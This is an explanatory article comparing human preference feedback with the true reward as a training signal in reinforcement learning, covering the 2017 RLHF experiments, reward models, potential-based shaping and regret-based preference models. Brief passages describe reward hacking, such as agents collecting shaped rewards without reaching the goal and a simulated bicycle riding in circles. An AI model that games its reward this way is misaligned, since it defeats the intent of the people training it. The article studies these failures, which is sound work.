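# Human preference feedback versus the true reward as a training signal

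## Rewards, human labels and what "better" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a programmer usually writes the rule that produces it, based on points in a video game or the speed of a simulated robot, for example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces that rule with people's judgements. A person compares two samples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and after enough such choices a second program can estimate which behaviour people would favour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the idea to two papers from 2011. The method became famous in 2022, when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

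In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human feedback, and on a few tasks these agents did better than ones trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers had hoped to do nearly as well, which roughly fits the view that human feedback is a substitute for a score, useful where nobody can write one down and second-best where somebody can. Whether to expect the same result elsewhere depends on what the agents receive in each case and on what "better" means.

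### How an agent learns from reward

The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. At each step the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action), and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature. The policy starts out more or less random, and the learning algorithm shifts it towards actions that tended to precede reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. Larger problems use the same loop, but the policy is a neural network and learning means adjusting its weights.

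Actions often pay off late, as anyone who has waited for a radiator will have noticed. The agent therefore maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Christiano and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 for their Atari games, in which the agent acted about 15 times a second. A point 100 steps away, or about seven seconds, then counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a point a minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth as much. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

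Rewards can be dense or sparse, depending on how often they give feedback. The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments had a dense reward, calculated at every step from positions, distances and velocities, so even a clumsy movement in the right direction affected it. A reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 for everything else is sparse. Suppose the way out leads through twenty two-way forks and a wrong turn ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random gets out about once in a million tries. Until it does, every attempt earns 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another.

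Engineers often respond with reward shaping: they add or change rewards so that the agent learns sooner which behaviour leads to success. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the price. A shaped reward may pay for things that merely tend to accompany success, and an agent can then collect the pay without the success, which is a case of reward hacking. (One restricted family of changes, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy as it was.)

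### Turning comparisons into a reward

No one can reward an agent at every step when it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a modest number of human judgements and used them to train a neural network called a reward model, whose output served as the reward.

A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked the left one as better, the right one as better, a tie, or "can't tell". The average answer took three to five seconds. The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and kept the rest. The reward model, for its part, assigns a number to each step of a clip, and these numbers add up to a total for the clip. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two totals. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from paired contests, turns them into a probability that the person prefers the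 first clip:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the gap between them affects the result. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Because only the gap matters, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the model's output to an average of zero and a constant spread before training on it.

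Fitting the model means choosing weights that make its predicted probabilities agree with the choices people made. Cross-entropy loss measures the disagreement. For a single comparison, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all comparisons, so a surprising choice changes the weights more than an expected one. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip and moves the two totals closer together. The researchers also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a contractor answers at random one time in ten. This lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%, however large the gap between the totals.

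The contractor judges a whole clip, 25 steps long in the Atari games, but the model has to divide the credit among the steps. A single comparison gives no information about how to divide it. Over thousands of comparisons, the model comes to predict high rewards for the steps that keep appearing in preferred clips. The predicted reward is therefore dense, even if the original score was not.

From here on, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the reward model scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return computed from those scores. The agent never receives the game's own points. People keep labelling clips during training because an improving policy soon behaves in ways that the early clips did not contain. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the reward model is fitted to predict choices between clips, while the agent is trained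 to maximise the model's scores, so a model that predicts well can still lead to a poor policy.

The *RLHF Book* lists a few changes for language models. A prompt replaces the state, a complete answer replaces the action, and the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, usually with no discounting (γ = 1). The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, though people now compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas the contractors in 2017 compared two clips. Training also starts from a model that already writes competent text, so developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from it.

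### The signals under comparison

The true reward, or ground truth, is the score that the environment or a checker computes and that experimenters use to judge the result. In an Atari game it is the points, and for a language model doing mathematics it may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent can train directly on the true reward, and every comparison with human feedback uses such an agent as the baseline.

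Human labels are people's judgements of behaviour, here usually a choice between two clips or two answers. Synthetic labels are the same kind of choice, made by a program that looks up the true reward. Christiano and colleagues used such a program, which they called an oracle. Given two clips, it immediately chose the one that had earned more reward, or marked them as equal if they had earned the same, which happened fairly often in games where points are rare. Both kinds of label reach the agent through a reward model.

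Replacing the true reward with human labels changes both the form of the signal and the judge. Researchers need synthetic labels, which are computed from the true reward, to separate the two effects. Switching from the true reward to synthetic labels changes the signal from a number to a choice between clips, but keeps the same standard of judgement. Using human labels instead of synthetic ones then changes only the judge. If human and synthetic labels beat the true reward by the same amount on some task, the human judges were probably not the cause.

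A synthetic label contains less information than the true reward it is based on, because it records which clip earned more but not by how much. Any advantage it has over the true reward must come from making the existing information easier to learn from.

### What "better" can mean

The claim that human labels are better than the true reward may mean that the agent learns faster with them, that it has a higher true score when a fixed budget runs out, or that its behaviour is closer to what the designers want.

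Learning speed and the score reached within a training budget are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent trained on human labels reaches 50 points in one hour and levels off at 60, while an agent trained on the true reward takes three hours to reach 50 and levels off at 80. The agent trained on human labels learns faster and has the higher score if training stops after two hours, but it has the lower score if training stops after twenty. Saying that one signal did better therefore means little without saying when training stopped.

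The comparison also depends on what the budget counts. Researchers usually give both agents the same number of environment steps, which leaves out the cost of the labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost another $36 at the US minimum wage. For the same total, the agent with the true reward could have had more than twice the computing.

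Suppose the optimiser is perfect, meaning that it always finds the policy with the highest expected return for whatever reward it receives. Let J(π) be the expected true return of a policy π, and let π* be the policy the optimiser finds when it trains on the true reward. No policy has a higher J than π*, so training on any other signal, such as human labels or the advice of the world's best player, produces a policy π′ with J(π′) ≤ J(π*). This argument requires the agent to train on the same return that the experimenters use to judge it. With discounting, that condition holds only loosely, because the agent trains on a return that gives later points less weight, while researchers tend to report plain totals that count every point in full.

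So when training on another signal does produce a higher true score, the reason must be some limitation of the learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, accordingly define the optimal reward for a given agent and range of environments as the one that leads that agent to the highest average fitness. Fitness here plays the part of the true reward. Their simulated animal gained fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and many did better than rewards based on fitness alone. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about right, since animals with too strong an incentive to stay watered neglected to eat. The learning algorithm converges on the best policy for its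 reward if it runs for long enough, so the thirst penalty helped by making the animal learn faster.

Some limitations do not go away with time. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looked for worms in three corridors and could plan only a set number of steps ahead. The true reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The alternative reward added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently, which made its search more systematic. With no planning, the bird moved at random and the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps of planning, enough to see a worm from anywhere, the true reward was optimal. Between these extremes, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

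In a variant, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it. Trained on the true reward, the bird ate far fewer worms than one moving at random. With the bonus, it ate about twelve times as many as the random bird. More training would not have improved the bird's vision, so the claim that the true reward wins "in the end" depends on whether the learner's limits shrink as training goes on. Neither of these experiments involved human labels.

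A different problem arises when the score doesn't match the intended goal, which can happen even if the learner is flawless. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) attribute this problem to the designer's limitations, whereas the earlier work dealt with the agent's. They use "true reward" only for what the designer wants and call the written score a proxy. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer doesn't think of lava, and there is none where the robot is tested, but the robot later meets lava and drives through it. The written reward doesn't penalise this, so a stronger optimiser would take the same route. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the same premise, that designers' preferences are too complex to specify exactly and agents therefore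 optimise an approximation.

Human labels can help even when they lower the true score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the 2017 experiments, describes an agent for the racing game Enduro that learned from feedback to stay level with the other cars. The game gives points for passing cars, so the agent did poorly by the true reward even though it did what its trainers wanted. No score in the game could have measured that success, and Christiano and colleagues judged such behaviour by having people watch it. Labels are also an approximation, and when a person misjudges a clip, the reward model learns the mistake.

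Speed and score within a budget therefore depend on the learner's limitations, while closeness to the intended goal depends on how well the score measures that goal. There are three competing views of what the 2017 results mean for other tasks. OpenAI credited the human feedback, writing that sometimes "the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward". The opposing view is that human judgement is at best a head start, and that wherever success is measurable, an agent trained on the measurement will always do better in the end. The third view is that the gain comes from the form of the signal, a dense reward fitted to comparisons, which synthetic labels can provide without human involvement.

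## The 2017 experiments that raised the question

Christiano and colleagues trained separate agents on the true reward, synthetic labels and human labels for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, then compared them all by the true reward. Agents trained on human labels usually performed slightly worse than those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, but they performed better on a walking robot called Ant and in the racing game Enduro. On the robot tasks, to the researchers' surprise, agents trained on enough synthetic labels slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward.

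### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of them the agent had to balance a pendulum or a double pendulum on a cart, and in another it had to bring the tip of an arm to a target. The other five each had a differently shaped body, such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant, which the agent had to move to the right.

On each task the researchers trained one agent on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels. The human labels worked about as well as 700 synthetic ones on some tasks, but only about as well as 350 on others. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was better shaped.

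On Ant, the human labels did significantly better than the synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions to the contractors, who were told to look first for a robot standing upright, or failing that for one whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. A robot that has tipped over will not walk far, so a judge who prefers an upright one gives useful feedback long before the robot can walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

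The researchers claim only that human feedback beat synthetic labels on Ant, not that it beat the true reward. They also came up with the idea of favouring an upright posture, and the contractors only had to recognise it in a clip. The researchers could have written a larger bonus for that posture into the reward, but they don't report trying one. The result therefore suggests that a sentence of instructions can convey a useful hint better than a term in a formula. It is weaker evidence that people shape rewards well without such instructions.

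### Seven Atari games

Contractors supplied 5,500 labels for each Atari game. Before labeling, they played the game for five minutes. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The researchers blacked out the score display, since a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. In Enduro, they also covered the speedometer.

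Human labels did less well on the games than on the robots. In most games they performed about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. At that rate, 5,500 human labels are equivalent to about 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because contractors made mistakes, because different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, or because they worked at an uneven pace, which can concentrate labels on similar situations.

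Agents trained on synthetic labels also did worse in some games than agents trained on the true reward. With 3,300 labels, they matched or nearly matched those agents in BeamRider and Pong. They eventually came close in Seaquest and Qbert, but learned more slowly, and they never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. In Breakout they reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. Human error can't explain these shortfalls, because no human judged the clips.

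In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, the agent did worse with human labels. It never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. *Learning through human feedback*, a DeepMind blog post by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), is blunter than the paper and says the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

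Enduro was the clearest win for human labels. The baseline used A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from recent play. An untrained A3C agent drives more or less at random and seldom passes another car, so it has little reward to learn from. Synthetic labels share this weakness, since two clips without points count as a tie. A person can still prefer a clip of a car gaining on the traffic to one of a car stuck at the roadside. Christiano and colleagues say that the labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing cars and that this shaping let the agent outperform A3C, but they report no separate test of this explanation. The instructions mentioned only passing and being passed, so in this game the shaping seems to have come from the labellers.

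They add that the result was comparable to what DQN achieves. DQN is another reinforcement learning algorithm, which estimates the return from each possible action and stores past experience so that it can learn from it repeatedly. It reached its Enduro score by training on the game's own points, so the true reward contained enough information to reach that level, although A3C had failed to use it.

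A follow-up experiment supports this reading. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) replaced A3C with an improved version of DQN and trained agents on nine games, with and without recordings of an expert player. Most of their labels were synthetic. Enduro was the only game in which the agents outperformed the expert in every condition, including those with synthetic labels and no recordings. The expert was relatively poor at Enduro and so fairly easy to beat. Still, synthetic labels had given A3C little help but were enough for DQN to outperform the expert, so the advantage of human labels in 2017 depended on the learning algorithm.

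### Single runs and altered tasks

The human result on each task comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. Separate runs of the same algorithm often end with different scores. If human and synthetic labels were equally good, the one human run would still beat all five synthetic runs on a robot task one time in six, and all three on a game one time in four. Over eight robot tasks and seven games, that makes about three such wins by luck. Luck is a less plausible explanation for Enduro, where the baseline had trouble learning at all, but one run gives a poor estimate of how large the advantage was.

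The labelling varied too. A researcher rather than a contractor gave the feedback for Reacher (the arm) and Cheetah, and a contractor labelling Hopper did not follow the usual schedule. A public reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's work did not test the Enduro win. Its main milestones were Pong with synthetic labels and the Enduro agent trained with human labels to keep level with other cars.

Christiano and colleagues also altered the tasks. Some robot simulations normally end an episode when the robot falls over, and Atari agents normally receive a signal when they lose a life. Agents can learn about the task from these cues even without a reward, so the researchers removed them. In the robot tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. This was a sensible way to test whether labels alone were enough, but it also deprived the agents of useful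 information. On Ant, the instruction to prefer an upright robot may have partly made up for that loss.

The researchers also changed the true reward, which they used to compare the agents, to make it easier for people to judge. The original robot rewards subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers dropped this penalty because the contractors could not see torques in the videos.

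In the Atari games, the "true reward" used for training differed from the score reported in the results. The standard setup clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large prize counts for no more than a single point. An agent trained on another signal could therefore score higher than one that optimised the clipped reward perfectly.

The comparison on the robot tasks was also uneven because the researchers gave agents trained on a learned reward an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varying their actions. They added it because the reward model kept changing, so the agents needed to keep exploring. The extra exploration could explain some of the slight advantage of 1,400 synthetic labels over the true reward. One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference argued that synthetic labels should do strictly worse than the true reward used to generate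 them, called their wins "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by its value, the reward likely to follow from the situation it shows. If so, human labels would contain some reward shaping even if nobody had asked for it.

### Live feedback on Atari Bowling

Human feedback had another win the same year, with a different method. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people rate an agent's behaviour as good or bad while watching it play. A neural network learned to predict these ratings for each action in each situation, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted rating. It never added up future rewards, so only the trainer's ratings could take later consequences into account. Since people react with a delay, the method applied each rating to whatever the agent had done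 between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

The researchers tested the method on Bowling, where the player moves up or down, releases the ball and may spin it once on its way to the pins. A perfect game is worth 270 points. Points arrive only after the ball reaches the pins. Several earlier algorithms had scored between 35 and 70 even after days of training. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen.

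On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after fifteen. Six of the nine agents became better players than their trainers. A person may recognize a good throw without being able to make one, and *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a trainer's own skill does not limit the agent's performance.

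Warnell and colleagues compared their agents with two algorithms that trained on the game's points, A3C and Double DQN (a refinement of DQN). Neither learned anything useful in fifteen minutes. The comparison is hardly fair, since both need far more play, but in earlier published results such algorithms still failed at Bowling after 50 to 100 million steps. The human-trained agents also beat the original TAMER method, which uses a simpler model of the trainer's ratings, and the previous best method for the game, which learns from recordings of people playing.

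The experiment had no synthetic feedback, so it can't separate the effect of having a human judge from the effect of the signal's form. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, and a program could have waited for the same moment and sent the number of pins as its rating. The throw and the spin usually happened two to four seconds before the trainer responded, which is inside the window that the method treats as relevant. The method therefore had a built-in way to credit the actions that earned the points, whereas other algorithms have to learn which actions those were. When the researchers tried a timing rule that gave less weight to the throw and spin, the agents did worse.

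### Later scores on Enduro and Bowling

Agents have since mastered both games without human feedback. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, a more efficient successor, and published scores for both agents. The table compares these scores with the human reference scores listed in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025).

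| Player | Enduro | Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 860 | 161 |
| Agent57 after 1 billion frames | 437 | 34 |
| Agent57 after 90 billion frames | 2,349 | 240 |
| MEME after 200 million frames | 2,339 | 262 |
| MEME after 1 billion frames | 2,361 | 262 |

An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play and 90 billion is about 48 years. The 2017 Atari agents also trained for 200 million frames, in 50 million steps of four frames each. With the same amount of play, MEME scored more than two and a half times the human reference at Enduro. MEME's scores after 200 million frames were almost the same when Kapturowski and colleagues made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead of its new choice, so it hadn't just memorised a fixed sequence of moves.

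The most useful comparison is between the two rows for 1 billion frames. Agent57 and MEME trained on the same kind of reward for the same amount of play, yet Agent57 scored well below the human reference in both games and MEME scored well above it. MEME uses a modified learner that, among other changes, spreads the effects of a rare reward faster through the agent's estimates. A poor score at Enduro or Bowling can therefore reflect a slow learner even when the reward is good enough, as the 2017 comparison between A3C and DQN also suggested.

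However, neither agent trained on the score alone. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met in the current game or in its training so far. Agent57 learns 32 policies that differ in their discount factor and in the weight they give this bonus, and a controller favours the policies that score the most points in the game. The bonus resembles the one that helped Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird search for worms. The scores therefore show that an agent can master both games without a human judge, but not that it could have done so without an added reward.

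The later scores undermine the use of Enduro as an example of a game where the true reward isn't good enough. In the 2025 list of six agents, the weakest scored 642 at Enduro and the other five scored more than 1,700. But these scores don't show that human labels would do worse than the true reward in a fair comparison. MEME is a much stronger learner than the agents of 2017, and it might have done better than they did with human labels too.

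Bowling has stayed difficult for longer. Four of those six agents scored between 30 and 47, about as badly as the algorithms that Warnell and colleagues beat in 2017, while the other two reached 250 and 265. According to the table, even MEME succeeded only after 39 days' worth of play. MEME's score of 262 is close to a perfect game, but the human trainers needed only fifteen minutes to produce agents that could beat a professional tester, so their advantage in speed remains large.

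## The case for human feedback: people reward progress before the score does

An agent that learns only from the score has to wait for points and then work out, over many attempts, which earlier actions led to them. A person who sees the agent making progress can reward it before it scores, which would explain why human labels did well on Ant and Enduro.

The obvious danger of rewarding progress is that an agent may repeatedly make progress without ever reaching the goal. Defenders of human feedback can respond with a 1999 theorem on which early rewards are harmless and with more recent work on how people compare clips.

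### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few states in which every step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3 points, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. With unlimited time, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

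The remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attached a number φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. The potential can express a guess about how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus a bonus of

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back a bonus of −3. A round trip then earns no bonus at all and still costs 2 points. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

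The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted bonuses come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The +γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second. The terms for every later state except the last cancel in the same way, so the sum reduces to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this sum to prove the result. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and leaves only −φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that, for the same reason, a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

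For tasks that end, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives only one condition on the potential, which is that it must be zero in every final state. Otherwise the leftover term depends on where and when the agent finishes, which its policy affects.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment, apart from rescaling the reward. So an engineer who knows little about a task in advance can rely only on this family of bonuses to leave the best policy unchanged.

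The guarantee helps the case for human feedback because it holds even if the potential is wrong. Somebody who overrates a dead end can't make it the best place for the agent to stay. They can still delay the agent, though. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed of learning depends on the choice of potential.

### The ideal potential

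The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Write V*(s) for the value under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Now use V* as the potential. The shaped reward for a step is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), and because r + γV*(s′) averages out to Q*(s, a), the agent receives on average

Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

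This quantity is the optimal advantage, written A*(s, a). It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action, by the amount of return that the action gives up. No further bonus could make the agent's problem much easier, because an action's immediate reward already accounts for all its later consequences. An agent that considered only its immediate reward would still act optimally.

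For example, suppose an agent can step left or right along a corridor with states 0 to 4. Stepping left from state 0 hits the wall and leaves the agent in place. Reaching state 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, state 3 has a value of 1 because the reward is one step away, and states 2, 1 and 0 have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. State 4 has a value of zero, under the precaution about final states.

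| State | Value | True reward, left | True reward, right | Shaped reward, left | Shaped reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | −0.073 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

A step left from state 2 has a true reward of 0 and moves the agent from a state worth 0.9 to one worth 0.81, so the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. A step right from the same state earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Even the final step from state 3 into state 4 now earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the agent has already received credit for being in state 3.

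With the true reward, an agent that starts in state 0 and moves at random takes 20 steps on average to earn anything. A simple learning algorithm then updates its estimate only for the last step, and the effect spreads back towards the start over later attempts. With the shaped reward, the first wrong step already earns less than a right one would.

The ranking of routes stays the same, as the theorem requires. An agent that walks straight to the exit has a true return of 0.729 and a shaped return of 0. If it takes one step back from state 2 on the way, its true return is 0.590 and its shaped return is −0.139. In both cases the shaped return is lower than the true return by 0.729, the potential of the starting state.

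Anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, but a rough estimate can also help. Klassen describes two of the tests in the 1999 paper. In one, an agent crossed a grid, losing 1 point per step, and a fifth of its moves went in a random direction. The researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves, and also tried half that amount. In the other, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. A person can judge at a glance how far the agent still has to go or how many flags it has collected.

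Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that several common algorithms make the same updates whether they receive the shaping bonuses or start with the potential as their estimate of the return. For these algorithms, a potential is only a good first guess. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification. Whether or not it does extend, this kind of shaping can at most speed up learning. It cannot improve the final policy.

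### How people compare two clips

An engineer writes down a potential, but the contractors in 2017 only chose between two clips. Whether their choices carry the same kind of information depends on what people consider when choosing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Most later work has made the same assumption.

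Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people judge differently. They proposed that a person prefers the clip with less regret, meaning the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. The regret of a clip is the sum, over its steps, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. The rest of the Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was:

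P(first clip preferred) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

When nothing is random and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip equals the value of its first state, minus the rewards in the clip, minus the value of its last state. A person who judges by regret therefore considers how good the starting and ending states are, which the partial-return model leaves out.

The two models often disagree, as the next table shows. The first example is from a grid where every step subtracts 1 point, so any two steps subtract 2 points regardless of direction.

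| Choice | Partial return favours | Regret favours |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal, or two steps away from it | Neither: −2 in both | Towards the goal: regret of 0 against 4 |
| A car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, or a car speeding at the wall but not yet touching it | The car about to crash | The car that escapes |
| Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, or not buying one | The winning ticket | Not buying |

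In games such as chess and football, where the reward stays constant until the end, the partial-return model predicts a 50% chance of either choice for almost any pair of clips. In the corridor, a step left and a step right from state 2 both earn 0, so a judge who added up rewards would also call them equal, as the oracle did in 2017 with clips that contained no points. A judge who follows the regret model picks the step right 54% of the time. That would rise to 97% if every reward in the corridor were 20 times larger, which is equivalent to making the judge more decisive.

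Labels based on regret can also show which choice is best in cases where labels based on total points can't. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10 points. A judge who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank the win first, the safe choice second and the loss third, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so no number of these labels could show whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret are always enough to find a reward with the same best policies as the true reward, and that labels based on partial return sometimes aren't.

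To find out which model fits real people, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid of 100 cells. The destination was worth $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The workers practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

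The regret model predicted these choices better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model gave the choice a person made a typical probability of 57%, and the partial-return model 54%. The difference is small, and both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. But the values of the first and last states mattered even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, which the partial-return model cannot explain.

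The choice of model also affected learning. With batches of about 20 to 90 human labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had given the partial-return model an advantage by collecting a second round of labels purely to help it. Without those labels, the reward learned under that model produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

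Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency, and some ways to change it, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They trained ten people to judge by partial return and then gave them a new game about a spaceship. The trained people's choices fitted the partial-return model less well than the choices of ten untrained people fitted the regret model. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, shifted the answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret. Only nine people answered each version of the question.

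The 2017 experiments told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen". This instruction resembles the question about immediate outcomes more than the one about decisions, so the contractors may have judged less by regret than people do when left to themselves. In both later studies, people knew exactly what everything in the game was worth. The results show how people turn a known reward into a preference, which is easier than judging a robot's gait.

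### From preferences to a shaped reward

Most researchers who collect human preferences still fit the 2017 reward model, which assumes people judge by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked what that model learns if people judge by regret instead.

Both assumptions use the Bradley-Terry formula to compare two clips by their totals of g(s, a), a number assigned to each step. If people judge by partial return, g is the true reward. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage, A*, because the regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. In both cases, the fitting procedure finds the g that makes the observed choices most likely, whatever researchers call it. So a reward model fitted to regret-based preferences approximates A*, and engineers who then train an agent on it are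 using the optimal advantage as a reward.

As the corridor example showed, shaping the true reward with the ideal potential turns it into the optimal advantage. People who judge by regret would therefore supply a fully shaped reward without needing to know about potentials. Training on this reward is also safe if the fit is exact. No action earns more than zero, so no policy can have a positive return. Every state has an action that earns exactly zero, so an agent can always achieve a return of zero. It does so by taking only the best actions, which are also the ones the true reward favours.

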